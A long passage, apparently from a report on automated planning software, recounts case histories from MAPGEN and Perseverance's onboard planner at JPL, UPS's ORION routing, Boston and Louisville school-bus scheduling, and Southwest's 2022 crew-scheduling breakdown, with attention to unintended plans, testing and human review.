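Operators could also drag activities by hand. MAPGEN stopped an activity at the edge of its permitted range and adjusted others that depended on it. If two activities could not overlap, dragging one towards the other pushed the second along. To swap them, the operator needed a separate command that temporarily set aside the order in which the planner had placed them.

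### Seventeen hours of work in twelve and a half

MAPGEN sometimes left an activity out of the plan, and the operator had to find out why. Bresina and colleagues wrote that the clearest lesson of their experience was the need for better explanations, above all of what the planner could not do.

MAPGEN could already list a smallest set of constraints that could not all hold together, which specialists call a minimal nogood. Operators found these lists useful when entering the scientists' constraints. In the middle of planning, however, a list could contain hundreds of constraints, and only the developers used these lists, to debug the software.

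In *Explanations and Recommendations for Temporal Inconsistencies*, Bresina and Morris (2006) work through a real case from the mission. The operator wanted to add a reading with an X-ray spectrometer on the rover's arm. Scientists required it to come before a second X-ray reading, which had to come before work with the arm's Mössbauer spectrometer. A radio contact with an orbiter was fixed at 44,874 seconds (about 12 hours 28 minutes) after the start of the plan.

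The first reading took 31,159 seconds and the second 29,440. Moving the arm and switching on the Mössbauer spectrometer took 220 seconds, and another 420 had to pass before the contact. Going through these steps in order and then back from the contact to the start of the plan gives

$$31{,}159 + 29{,}440 + 220 + 420 - 44{,}874 = 16{,}365$$

A positive total means the constraints contradict one another, because the plan would have to begin 16,365 seconds after it begins. The work needed about 17 hours, so the plan was more than four and a half hours too short.

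The operator would not have seen this arithmetic in the raw list of 49 constraints. The list split the X-ray readings into separate steps for moving the arm, switching on, collecting data and switching off, with more constraints to link them. The Mössbauer spectrometer could not be switched on during the contact, so the planner had earlier decided to switch it on beforehand, though it could just as well have chosen afterwards. This choice was important, but MAPGEN did not display such choices.

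Building the plan in pieces helped people understand it, but it also made these conflicts more common and so caused some of the refusals that puzzled them. A planner that considers all the requests together can take the first X-ray reading into account when it schedules the Mössbauer work. MAPGEN had already scheduled that work when the operator asked for the reading.

Bresina and Morris shortened the list by merging steps that belonged together. For instance, they replaced nine constraints inside the first X-ray reading with a single duration of 31,159 seconds. This conflict came from a simplified domain model, and merging reduced it from 30 constraints to nine. On conflicts from the mission itself, merging typically made the lists almost ten times shorter.

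Even a tenfold reduction leaves 30 constraints out of 300, so they also wrote a short explanation in words. They first told the operator how far the second X-ray reading would have to move to make room for the new one, then explained why it could not move that far, naming the planner's own decision to put the Mössbauer work before the contact. They described only in general terms the constraints the operator probably already knew about.

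The software then suggested taking the Mössbauer work out of the plan, adding the X-ray reading, and putting the Mössbauer work back in. This succeeded without losing any activity, because the planner now put the Mössbauer work after the contact. Bresina and Morris say that both X-ray readings then fitted before the contact, but by their figures the second would have continued for more than four hours after the contact began. The planner evidently allowed the reading and the contact to overlap.

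The software did not test its suggestions before showing them, and following one could create a new conflict. It also explained only conflicts that appeared before the planner had tried any position for the new activity. When every possible position failed for a different reason, it had no single list to compress. Bresina and Morris did not test the explanations on operators, who were few and busy running the rovers, so the compression figures show only that the lists became shorter, not that people understood them better.

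### Inspecting plans and waiving rules

By 2009 operators used MAPGEN mainly to inspect plans. Barrett, Bass and colleagues (2009), in *A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations*, explain that staff began with a spreadsheet showing when the rover would be awake, when it could communicate and how much energy it would have left. They could often draft this outline in less than 15 minutes, and scientists used it to see how many observations they could ask for. Planning activities for a single Martian day had at first taken up to four hours, but with the outline staff could often plan up to three days in less than 45 minutes.

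After months of experience, staff knew which features most plans shared, and they put them into the spreadsheet before MAPGEN ran. Most observations then simply followed one another within a set period. If the plan used too much power, the operator shortened or deleted some activities and moved others earlier, changing as little as possible.

The software treated the order of the observations as constraints, although some of that order was only for convenience. Moving an observation to another day broke those constraints and took so much effort that people rarely asked for it. A good plan that needed such a move would probably never have come up.

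Barrett and colleagues also report that managers sometimes formally waived a flight rule because it did not apply in the circumstances or because breaking it might reduce the danger to a spacecraft already in trouble. Operators then wanted a plan that was invalid under the domain model, but MAPGEN always kept its underlying plan free of violations. Its developers had designed a way to switch rules off and on but never got the chance to build it.

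The team working on software for the next two Mars missions gave users more control. Specialists had studied the rovers' operations for 90 days, and *Planning Applications for Three Mars Missions with Ensemble* (Aghevli, Bachmann and colleagues, 2006) reports that people found it disconcerting for activities to "jump around" for no apparent reason, even to correct a violation. In the new design, the planner listed violations and tried to explain them, but repaired them only on request. It marked every activity it had moved, and the user could undo the changes or leave the violation in place.

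For the Phoenix lander, the team left out the spacecraft's domain model. The planner checked only the timing constraints that users entered, while another program checked the flight rules. On Spirit and Opportunity, an expert had written the model by hand, and it often stopped matching the mission's list of activities. For the Mars Science Laboratory rover, the team intended to generate the model automatically from that mission's own list. Bresina and Morris (2007), in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*, confirm that experience with MAPGEN influenced the new rover's ground system.

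### Rosetta and Mars Express

Published accounts of European missions do not seem to include a comparable case of operators refusing valid plans. The European Space Agency's Rosetta mission to a comet stopped using an automated scheduler for a different reason. According to JPL, which supplied the software, Rosetta's planners used a version of ASPEN from spring 2014 to spring 2015 to produce about 28 plans, each covering roughly a month. The most complex contained 2,014 observations. After the spacecraft went into a protective safe mode in spring 2015, staff began planning observations without a definite trajectory and stopped using the scheduler. They kept using a related tool to plan data storage and downloads until the mission ended in September 2016, which also suggests that distrust of automation was not the cause.

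People played a large part in Rosetta's planning throughout. ESA's *RSGS* describes ASPEN's role as a first, high-level check of whether the instruments' resource and pointing needs could be met. Staff then worked out the detailed plan with the instrument teams, using different software.

This version of ASPEN placed activities greedily in order of priority, and its designers deliberately made it slower so that people could follow how it built a schedule. Even when one constraint had ruled out a time, the scheduler still checked the others. For example, an observation might be impossible on Tuesday because the spacecraft will be pointing the wrong way. A faster scheduler would stop there, and an engineer who fixed the pointing might then discover that there was also too little power. Rosetta's staff could see both problems at once when they revised the schedule by hand.

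In ESA's *Artificial intelligence boosts science from Mars*, Alessandro Donati, who led the agency's work on new mission technologies, recalls that staff used to schedule Mars Express's data downloads by hand. The work was tedious, and new data still sometimes overwrote old data that the spacecraft had not yet sent to Earth.

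## Supply chains, delivery routes, airline crews and school buses, 2001 to 2023

Staff on the Mars missions could review a plan and reject it before a spacecraft acted on it. In civil logistics, plans often reach drivers, passengers and parents without such close review. When a plan goes badly enough, auditors or politicians investigate, so the record includes details that the companies and officials might not have chosen to publish.

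### Nike's shoe orders

In 2000, Nike's planning software from i2 Technologies called for thousands more Air Garnett shoes than customers wanted and thousands too few Air Jordans. CIO's *Nike Rebounds* puts the lost sales at more than $100 million. Nike told the magazine that the software was slow, had bugs and did not work well with Nike's other systems, and that Nike's planners had too little training. i2 blamed how Nike had customised the software.

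Neither company appears to have published the forecasts or rules behind the orders, so outsiders can't tell whether the cause was a wrong input, a wrong rule or a bug. E-Commerce Times' *i2 Falls on Reported Link to Nike Woes* reported that Philip Knight, Nike's chairman, blamed weak footwear revenue in the United States as well as the software.

Nike says it had fixed the software by autumn 2000, but it was still warning investors about the effects in February 2001. That spring it stopped using i2's forecasts for short- and medium-range sneaker planning and moved the work to a system based more on actual orders. Staff also began checking whether the results of each run made sense.

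### UPS tries its routes in a car

The parcel company UPS has about 55,000 drivers in the United States, who each make 140 to 160 stops on a typical day. For decades, drivers roughly followed a base route, a fixed path through the streets of their area, and adjusted it using their judgement. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes how the company replaced much of that judgement with ORION, software that orders each driver's stops. All the authors worked at UPS and were preparing for a prize competition, but they openly call the first version of ORION a failure.

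That version looked for the cheapest order of stops that met every customer's time window. It had to be fast, because drivers leave as soon as their vans are loaded, and one wasted minute per driver per day would cost UPS $15 million a year. To test it, the team put a simulator on a tablet and followed the recommended routes in a car. After several months they concluded that drivers could not use the routes. UPS halted the tests and gave the team 12 months to prove the idea or shut the project down.

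ORION's routes changed too much from day to day. A regular pattern helped drivers use what they knew, such as when to avoid a school because its pupils were leaving. ORION also did not account for how workers had loaded the van, so drivers would have spent longer looking for packages. It scheduled deliveries to businesses near the end of the day, when drivers were supposed to be collecting packages from them.

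These problems came mostly from preferences missing from the software. UPS had delivered packages for about a century but had few written rules about what made a route good, much like the factories where human schedulers kept their knowledge in their heads. Giving each business a time window was difficult and caused other problems.

The maps also put some customers in the wrong place, and some journeys took much longer or shorter than predicted. A map error affects every route through the same street until somebody corrects it, so it is more like a fault in the domain model than an error in one day's order file.

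The team spent months building routes by hand for a single van in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, to find out what a usable route looked like. The engineers argued, sometimes heatedly, about what "consistency" meant. Eventually they decided to bring back the base route. From past deliveries they worked out a range of usual positions for each customer, such as third to tenth, and charged the planner for going outside it. In simplified notation, ORION minimises

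$$\text{travel} + \text{waiting} + \text{lateness} + \sum_i (a_i e_i + b_i l_i)$$

where $e_i$ is the number of places by which customer $i$ comes too early in the route, $l_i$ is the number of places too late, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the charges per place.

Suppose a shop is usually between third and tenth on the route, but the cheapest route puts it sixtieth, and the charge is 10 cents for each place past tenth. These prices are made up, since UPS keeps the details of the algorithm secret. Leaving the shop sixtieth adds $5 to the cost. If ORION can move it to tenth for $3 of extra driving, it will. If the move costs $8, the shop may stay sixtieth or end up somewhere in between.

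A very high penalty for leaving the old base route would reproduce that route and save nothing. Penalties for changing a factory's orders have the same problem. Local planners could adjust the ranges, and at Christmas, when vans are full, they might keep drivers close to the base route. The team also raised the penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets.

In October 2007, after about ten months of this work, the team took UPS's vice president of industrial engineering on a demonstration ride. Halfway through, he stopped the ride and asked whether the company had been telling drivers to do the wrong thing for years and rewarding them for it. Some of the differences from normal practice were improvements. One new route, for example, was 30 miles shorter than the driver's own.

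### From 21 drivers to 55,000

In 2008 UPS tried ORION on every route at a small delivery centre in York, Pennsylvania. The team tested a whole centre because improving one route can make another worse. At first the overall result was no better, and a clear benefit required corrected data, better maps and training.

| Year | Drivers using ORION |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 21 |
| 2009 | 68 |
| 2010 and 2011 | 268 |
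| 2012 | 1,697 |
| 2013 | 7,150 |
| 2014 | 20,094 |
| 2015 | 38,456 |
| 2016 (expected) | 55,000 |

Each centre had to show better results for at least two weeks before the deployment team moved on. Preparing one route initially took an estimated 17 days of work, much of it spent on the map. The team used GPS records from vans and drivers' handheld computers to cut this to six days, or about 330,000 days of work for 55,000 routes.

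UPS put ORION's total cost at $295 million. By December 2015 the system had saved $320 million, a figure that a finance group outside the project had checked. UPS expected to save $300–400 million a year once every driver was using it.

Some routes still looked odd. Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* describes how ORION sent a driver past several homes with deliveries due, then back to them later in the day. Jack Levis, who helped lead the project, said that stopping at those homes first might have ruled out a more efficient choice or made other deliveries late. If he was right, the plan was unexpected but worked as intended. Holland and colleagues admit that ORION misses things a person would easily notice and that some drivers can do better.

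### Boston's start times

School districts often stagger their start times so that one bus can serve several schools each morning. Choosing the start times and bus routes together is therefore a planning problem. In 2016, Boston's school district held a competition to find better methods, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* (Bertsimas, Delarue and colleagues, 2020) reports that the team's routing software cut the bus fleet by 7 percent in summer 2017. According to The 74, an education news site, the software did in 30 minutes what had taken ten staff 3,000 hours.

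The new start times never took effect. The district announced them as final in December 2017, then withdrew them later that month after parents protested. It continued to work with the team on transport. Dimitris Bertsimas, who led the research, told K-12 Dive that when a change hurts people's own children, "it is hard to see the big picture".

That is partly true, since a timetable can be better on average and still much worse for particular families. But the district had asked for new start times, and there is no sign in these accounts that the software broke a rule. People disagreed about whose preferences should count, and by how much. Better modelling could have shown officials which families would lose out, but they would still have had to judge whether the benefits to other families justified those losses.

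### Jefferson County's bus routes

Bertsimas's company, Dynamic Ideas, turned the Boston work into a commercial product. Trading as AlphaRoute, the company won a contract in 2021 to plan start times and bus routes for Jefferson County Public Schools in Louisville, Kentucky. John Hanlon, formerly chief operating officer of Boston's schools, became AlphaRoute's chief executive.

Jefferson County ended the 2022–23 school year with 731 bus routes, but staff expected to have only about 550 drivers the following August. Officials had also approved a new school choice plan, which staff estimated would need another 100 to 125 routes. The most detailed account of what followed is Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, an audit that the district commissioned and released in March 2024.

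The district's stated objective was to increase efficiency so as to improve students' experience, with later starts for older students, less crowded buses and shorter rides. AlphaRoute's notes turned this into reducing the number of buses and moving many middle and high schools to start after 8:00. They left out the shorter rides. AlphaRoute also changed several of the figures that the district had supplied for its first scenario:

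| Setting | District's answer | AlphaRoute's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Time for each student to get on or off | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the morning bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
| Arrival before afternoon dismissal | Ideally 15–20 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Longest ride | Target had been 60 minutes | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet schools |
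| High school students per bus | Up to 66 | 55 |

Magnet schools offer special programmes and draw students from a wide area. All of these changes, except the one to the number of students per bus, made it easier to find a plan with few buses but harder to run the buses on time.

Consider a made-up run with 12 stops and 40 students. Under the district's figures, loading takes

$$12 \times 60 + 40 \times 10 = 1{,}120$$

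seconds, or 18 minutes 40 seconds. Under AlphaRoute's it takes half that. If the district was right, a bus due five minutes before the bell arrives 4 minutes 20 seconds after it. If the bus then makes two more runs like this, with no slack between them, it reaches its third school 23 minutes late.

The district's question marks suggest that its staff were guessing. AlphaRoute's figures may also have been guesses. Timing buses for a few mornings would have shown whose figures were more accurate.

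The district also allowed afternoon buses to arrive up to 40 minutes after dismissal. Some staff believed they had told AlphaRoute to use this allowance only in exceptional cases, but AlphaRoute's January 2023 draft listed it as generally acceptable, and the final schedule used it widely. A 35-minute wait for children was therefore within the software's rules. This is a clear case of a valid but unintended plan, and a scheduling penalty for each minute of waiting might have prevented it.

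The routes also mostly omitted two schools and provided no stops for about 1,500 students who had kept places at their old schools, which suggests missing or misread input. Some buses broke the 40-minute limit, so those parts of the plan were invalid. The district had supplied a list of everyone entitled to a seat, without estimating how many would use one. In December 2023 drivers counted about 51,000 morning riders out of nearly 63,000 eligible students.

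A good plan may have been possible despite the driver shortage. Anne Arundel County in Maryland had slightly more eligible students and a larger area, and managed with 519 buses. It used actual ridership to decide how many students to assign to each bus.

### Three weeks to check the routes

The district had expected the main routes in March. It received an incomplete set on 10 July 2023 and the final set around 17 July, 23 days before school opened. AlphaRoute later told the auditors that this version was meant to be only about 80 percent complete. Louisville Public Media (2024) reported that Hanlon disputed the audit's timeline.

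Until then, managers had seen the proposed start times, the number of buses and charts of how many would be on the road through the day, but they had no list of journey times for each bus. They had also kept the transport department out of most of the planning, partly because some staff thought its specialists lacked experience or wouldn't be objective.

The department's coordinators and the school principals found the problems soon after they saw the routes. In the auditors' survey, 77 percent of principals recalled having major concerns, and most of those with any concerns had told somebody. Several days before school opened, district leaders had a report listing more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. When one school's staff pointed out that some buses weren't due until more than an hour after dismissal, the central office essentially told them to see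 what happened on the first day.

On that day, 9 August, 68 percent of the morning buses with GPS data arrived after the bell. The figure rose from 45 percent for schools starting at 7:40 to 74 percent for those starting at 8:40 and 82 percent for those starting at 9:40, as expected if delays carried over from one run to the next. A few buses may have been wrongly recorded as late, because the district hadn't set up the tracking zones properly. Some children got home at nearly 10 p.m., according to WDRB's *JCPS responds to audit that blamed district, bus route service*. The district cancelled school for a week.

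AlphaRoute sent staff to help and reported that the district had added about 5,000 stops to its routes, often without updating the travel times or the bus's later runs. The total had risen from 33,363 to 38,389. The auditors replied that at least some of the additions had been necessary to fix the original plan. Their estimates for the missing students, schools and day-care stops, along with some smaller repairs, add up to 5,018, nearly the whole increase. The figures are too rough to support such a close match, since some of the categories probably overlap and neither side could say exactly why each stop had been added.

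AlphaRoute's travel times may still have been accurate. Coordinators added stops largely by hand, sometimes using Google Maps to estimate the extra minutes, and had no easy way to find out who was responsible for a bus's other runs. Adding a necessary stop to one run could make the bus late for the next school.

District managers accepted nearly all the auditors' recommendations but objected to how the lead auditor had presented them, as Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit* (2024) reports. Six days after the failed opening, the district had ordered routing software from another company, but progress was slow. When the auditors watched morning arrivals at 12 schools in January 2024, at least one bus was late at 10 of them.

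### Southwest's missing crews

In December 2022 a winter storm forced Southwest Airlines to cancel most of its flights at Denver and Chicago Midway, where a quarter of its crews were based. Other airlines recovered soon after the weather cleared, but Southwest needed eight days. It cancelled about 16,700 flights and stranded some two million passengers.

Watterson (2023), Southwest's chief operating officer, told the US Senate in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* that the crew software "didn't stop working". Crews usually worked three-day assignments, so one cancelled flight could leave later flights without a crew. Staff had to record each change before the software could reassign anyone, and they fell behind. Bob Jordan, the chief executive, said the software "was having to solve problems that were already in the past". If 300 changes arrived every hour and staff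 could enter only 200, 1,000 changes would be waiting after ten hours, and the newest would wait another five hours.

This looks mainly like a convergence failure, made worse by out-of-date inputs. Watterson also acknowledged that the software needed a new function to handle a large backlog of broken assignments, so faster data entry alone might not have been enough.

Murray (2023), the head of the pilots' union, told the same hearing about a problem closer to an unintended plan. *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, Murray's testimony, describes how Southwest used one program, Baker, to rearrange aircraft and passengers, and another, SkySolver, to assign crews. Baker was in effect missing a constraint, because it took little account of where the crews were. It could therefore produce a recovery plan that worked for the aircraft but left them without crews, and SkySolver's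 solution could contradict that plan.

Murray was a critic of the management, and Watterson's testimony doesn't mention Baker. But Murray's other evidence shows that the schedule made little use of the people available. Between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day were travelling as passengers. One did nothing else for five days, and his assignment ended in Phoenix, about 1,000 miles from his base. The airline also made 517 empty flights to reposition aircraft and crews, some on routes where it had just cancelled the passenger flights.

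To recover, Southwest made the scheduling problem smaller by cancelling two-thirds of its flights for three days. It moved crews and aircraft to where it needed them and resumed a full schedule on 30 December. Afterwards it began upgrading the crew software and arranged for extra staff to step in at the first sign of a backlog. A similar breakdown in October 2021 had already cost $75 million, and the union had been warning about the crew scheduling technology since 2014.

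### The cost of finding out late

| Case | When the problem stopped the plan | Recorded cost |
|---|---|---|
| ORION | Field trials | Several months of tests, then about ten months of redesign |
| Boston's start times | After the announcement, before any school changed its times | The district withdrew a decision it had already announced |
| Jefferson County | Full operation | A week without school, and months of late buses |
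| Southwest | Full operation | About $800 million |

These costs aren't directly comparable because the organisations differ greatly in size, much of Southwest's loss began with the weather, and UPS did not publish a separate figure for its failed trials. Even so, the ORION team could abandon its first routes without delaying any customer's delivery.

Early testing took a lot of time overall, since UPS needed nearly ten years to develop and deploy ORION. At UPS's rate of six days per route, preparing routes for Jefferson County's 567 buses would have taken about 3,400 days of work. To finish between 17 July and the first day of school, the district would have needed nearly 150 people working every day. The estimate is rough because school bus routes differ from parcel routes, but it gives some idea of how little the district could check in the time available.

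In March 2022, Jefferson County officials told the school board that a few schools would change their times that August, but they later decided to introduce everything at once in 2023. A trial at a few schools would probably have revealed the missing stops. It might not have shown how delays built up over the morning unless the same buses had made all their usual runs, which is a good reason to test a complete group of routes, as UPS did in York.

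## The Perseverance rover's onboard planner, from 2023

Like UPS, NASA's Perseverance team tested its planner on part of the job before relying on it fully. The rover landed on Mars in February 2021, and the onboard planner has managed its daily schedule almost continuously since 5 October 2023. JPL's engineers have described both the planner's benefits and its oddities in detail.

Earlier rovers had no such planner. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2007 proposal to run CASPER, the planner from Earth Observing One, on board Spirit and Opportunity was not approved. Engineers also considered an onboard scheduler for the next rover, Curiosity, but left it out.

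### The waste in a fixed timetable

On those rovers, and on Perseverance at first, staff on Earth set a fixed time for every activity, nap and heating period. They couldn't predict exactly how long a drive would take or how cold the motors would be, so they added generous margins. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines) cites a study of Curiosity in which activities used 28 percent less than planned, on average.

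Suppose staff allow two hours for a drive and it takes 90 minutes. With a fixed timetable, the rover keeps its computer on for the spare half hour while it waits for its next activity. Chien (2025) notes in *Trusted AI on Mars* that the rover uses more power than it generates whenever it is awake, so the wait drains the battery. The problem gets worse as the rover ages, because the output of its nuclear generator slowly declines.

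The onboard planner can reclaim some of that margin because it can use the drive's actual end time. Moffi, Chien and colleagues (2024) explain in *Simple Planner on Mars2020* that its designers aimed to reduce the largest inefficiencies, not to find the best possible plan, and accepted that some time and energy would still go unused. The whole system, including the tools on the ground, is called Simple Planner.

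### A scheduler and a controller

Operators send the rover a list of activities with permitted times, priorities, expected durations and energy use, and any dependence on other activities. The scheduler places the activities greedily in order of priority, without backtracking. For each activity, it rules out the permitted times when the activity would overload the power supply, run the battery too low or clash with something already scheduled, then chooses from the remaining times.

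The rover must warm its motors and some of its instruments before using them, which takes longer in the cold of the morning, so an activity's energy use depends on when it starts. To keep the calculation short, the scheduler divides the day into blocks of about ten minutes and treats the temperature as constant within each block.

A separate program, the controller, carries out the schedule. It runs about once a second and can move an activity without calling the scheduler (Gaines, 2025, *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*). Suppose the rover is due to take photographs from 10:00 to 11:00 and then drive, and the drive may start at any time from 10:30 to 12:00. If the photographs are finished at 10:40 and the motors are warm, the controller starts the drive then. If the motors are still too cold at 11:00, it keeps heating them and delays the drive. If the delay grows too long, it cancels that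 start time, and the scheduler looks for another one before 12:00.

The scheduler also runs when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected, when the rover wakes up, and about once an hour while it is awake. In the first year, a run took six seconds on average, below the engineers' estimate of just under 30 seconds and their upper limit of 60. Because the rover keeps working during a run, the scheduler can't place new activities in the next short period. The controller handles whatever is already due then.

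### Testing with plans from Mars

The mission team had hoped to start using the planner within 90 days of landing, but JPL paused the project in April 2020, and most of the testing for the first release took place in spring 2022. By then the testers had about 500 Martian days of real plans, with records of activity durations, hardware temperatures and battery charge.

*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) describes simulations that replayed plans from Martian days 100 to 600, converted to the new format, with the planner in control. For a period of fast driving between days 385 and 410, the team compared how far the rover might have driven with and without the planner. The replays took the place of formal tests with random variations, which Reich and Chien say would have been critical if the rover had used the planner from landing.

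Replays are limited as tests because the records contain only the conditions on a particular day, so a simulator has to supply what would have happened if, for example, the rover had driven an hour earlier. A Martian year lasts about 669 Martian days, so 500 days of plans also leave out roughly a quarter of the seasonal cycle. The testers could cover other conditions by feeding invented temperatures into the simulator, as they did in their heating tests.

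Most of the testing focused on one function at a time. Reich and Chien thought the scenario tests used for Earth Observing One would not be enough for a more complex vehicle in a more changeable environment. Parjan and Gaines report that 32 groups of tests covered 154 requirements for the first release and exposed 57 anomalies. For each one, engineers either fixed the software or found a workaround, such as a new flight rule. Reich and Chien later counted 35 groups, 182 test cases and 59 problem reports, but only 139 requirements and guidance items passed. They don't explain the lower figure, and the two counts may not cover the same items.

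The testers used four kinds of equipment:

| Equipment | What was real | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Plansim | The planner's code | Drafting tests quickly |
| Workstation Testset | All the flight software | Most formal tests, at six to eight times normal speed |
| Mission System Testbed | The software and the flight computer | Timing, and heating while the rover sleeps |
| Vehicle System Testbed | A nearly identical rover on Earth | System tests with real driving and imaging |

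### When one activity depends on another

Parjan and Gaines describe two groups of tests at length. The first dealt with links between activities. Because start times can move, operators need these links, for example to make sure the rover takes its post-drive photographs after the drive. In the table, an earlier activity that the rover aborted counts as finished.

| What the later activity requires of the earlier one | Earlier one succeeded | Earlier one failed | Earlier one never got a slot |
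|---|---|---|---|
| Completed with success | Can run | Cannot run | Cannot run |
| Finished | Can run | Can run | Cannot run |
| Finished or not scheduled | Can run | Can run | Can run |

In one test, the engineers set up four activities, A to D, each dependent on the one before, and let B run so long that there was no time left for C. When an activity could run only if the one before it had finished, the planner dropped D as well, although there was still time for it. When an activity could also run if the one before it had never been scheduled, D ran.

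Another test arranged activities the way the driving team planned to. The engineers made activity A fail, and activity C, which needed A to succeed, disappeared from the schedule. Two later activities still ran because their dependencies allowed for a missing predecessor.

The more tolerant link stops one failure from cancelling the rest of the day's activities, but it would also let the rover take post-drive photographs even if it hadn't driven. Such a plan would be valid, but whether the operators still wanted the photographs would depend on why they had asked for them.

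The planner treats any condition about an activity missing from the current plan and the previous two plans as false, even the condition that the activity has not been scheduled. In the test for this requirement, activity B could run only if activity X had not been scheduled. X did not exist, so B was not eligible, although ordinary logic would have allowed it to run. This is a cautious choice, because if an operator refers to the wrong activity by mistake, the planner holds back the dependent activity instead of running it.

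### A limited set of activities

The second group of tests concerned the number of activities the scheduler considers at once. The scheduler takes longer to run with more activities, so it works on a limited "considered set" and keeps the rest in a hopper. The set and the hopper can hold 100 activities in total. JPL had postponed this function to the second release, but moved it to the first after integration tests showed that plans covering several days needed more activities than expected.

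The testers used a plan with 20 activities and a limit of ten. The first schedule contained the ten with the highest priority, plus two radio contacts, which don't count towards the limit. As the rover worked through these, later runs added the remaining activities in two batches of five. In another test, the permitted time for one of the first ten had already passed, so the scheduler left that activity out and included the eleventh.

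An activity that merely fails to get a slot stays in the set, presumably because a slot may open up later. So in principle, several high-priority activities that don't fit could keep easier ones waiting. The tests confirmed that the software followed the requirement, but they could not show that the requirement would suit every plan.

### Three trials and two releases

*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes the three trials, between May and July 2023, in which the planner first controlled the real rover. The first trial lasted about 30 minutes and used dummy activities that moved nothing. The planner started some of them early or late and aborted those that ran too long. The second trial added radio contacts, sleep and heating, still with dummy activities. In the third, the planner ran a whole Martian day of real engineering and science activities.

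In August, staff held a rehearsal on the twin rover, using one day's results to plan the next. They met all the listed objectives except the one on heating that continued during the switch between plans, which they met only in part.

More than 150 people also took part in training sessions, and for about six months an expert on the planner joined each shift. Staff already had some experience with automated scheduling. Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues (2021) report that a scheduler on the ground had been setting the rover's sleep and heating times since March 2021, with a tool that explained its schedules to users. That scheduler, Copilot, uses the same algorithms as the onboard planner.

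The first release, in October 2023, kept activities in the order operators had given. Engineers compared it to an accordion, because activities could move earlier or later but not change places. The fixed order made the planner's behaviour much easier to predict, since ten activities can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. The release saved a lot of energy, but Waldram says it constrained plans too much. Lifting its restrictions became the team's top priority, apart from critical fixes.

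The second release let the planner reorder activities within the operators' constraints. It also allowed longer drives and introduced optional activities, which run only if there is enough time and energy. Hazelrig and colleagues say all the functions operators wanted were available by May 2024.

The rover also carried code for managing data volume, aiming for a preferred time for each activity, and pausing an activity during a radio contact, but JPL never switched these functions on. Waldram says the benefit of each did not justify the work of testing it and developing procedures for it. Moffi and colleagues had originally shown three releases, and they concluded that the simpler system was efficient enough to meet the mission's objectives.

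### Simulating the most likely day

The scheduler runs between five and 55 times per Martian day, averaging about 16. Even if each run had only two possible outcomes, 16 runs could produce 65,536 different days. Hazelrig and colleagues recount that the team first considered simulating many possible outcomes of each plan and preventing the bad ones. In practice, staff simulate the most likely day and deal with problems when they occur.

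This is more reasonable than it may sound because the rover's work has ordinary limits. For example, most cameras work only in daylight, and several instruments share the same mast or arm, so they can't all operate at once. The rover also has layered checks beneath the planner, as Earth Observing One did. Still, a simulation of the most likely day can miss a plan's rare bad outcome.

When something odd does happen, engineers can investigate it more easily than they could on Earth Observing One. The rover sends back a snapshot of the whole schedule and the conditions at the start of the run, so engineers don't have to reconstruct the starting state from small packets. A tool on the ground then reruns the scheduling code from those conditions and traces each step.

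### The planner in daily use

The planner's record has grown quickly:

| | To 29 January 2025 | To 25 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | 257 | 384 |
| Martian days covered | 429 | 656 |
| Scheduling runs | 6,917 | 10,688 |
| Activities requested by staff and carried out | 7,810 | 11,864 |
| Distance driven | 13 km | 17.4 km |
| Rock cores collected | 4 | 8 |

By December 2025 the totals had passed 400 plans and 700 Martian days, according to a later talk also titled *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026). Staff have gone back to fixed timetables only for software updates, for recovery from the rover's protective safe mode, and when the Sun came between Earth and Mars. The planner decides when to drive but not which route to take. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the rover also made drives planned by a language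 model.

The planner saved some of the most energy when activities failed. In October 2023, two attempts to collect a rock sample failed, and each time the planner switched the rover off instead of leaving it awake for the rest of the allotted period. Moffi and colleagues report that this saved about 1,000 watt-hours, nearly 40 percent of the battery's charge, so staff could try again without first recharging for a day. Earlier starts and longer drives also added nearly 800 metres to the distance driven in about the first year.

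### As early as allowed

Operators had to get used to how little the planner optimises. Hazelrig and colleagues write that experienced staff might be surprised that the rover doesn't choose times that need less heating. About nine times out of ten, an activity starts as early as its constraints allow, even if waiting would save energy. The team taught users to expect this and built a ground tool that looks for more energy-efficient times within the permitted window.

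An early start can also be a welcome surprise. A film of dust devils, set up as an optional activity, ran two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them. The scientist responded that "'optional' is our friend with OBP" (the onboard planner). But the planner had no information about when dust devils were likely, and its preferred-time function was never in use, so it could just as easily have moved the film to a worse time within the permitted window. Scientists can prevent that by narrowing the window, but then the activity is less likely to run.

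### A full battery

The battery charges while the rover sleeps, and it must not charge past 99.999 percent. Waldram explains that the planner keeps the computer on to use up the surplus. This has the unwelcome effect of draining the battery more than sending the surplus through the rover's bleed resistors, which turn it into heat.

Made-up figures can illustrate the reason. Suppose the generator supplies 100 watts, the sleeping rover uses 40 and the waking rover uses 150. If the battery is full and the rover sleeps for an hour, the resistors get rid of the spare 60 watt-hours. If the computer stays on for that hour instead, the rover uses the surplus and takes another 50 watt-hours from the battery, which it then needs 50 minutes of sleep to replace.

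The plan is valid because the battery never exceeds its limit. Keeping the computer on was also deliberate, and Hazelrig and colleagues rank control of waking and sleeping, including managing surplus power, as the planner's most useful function. The extra drain was unwelcome and looks most like the result of a missing preference, because the planner apparently has no penalty for using battery energy to keep the computer on.

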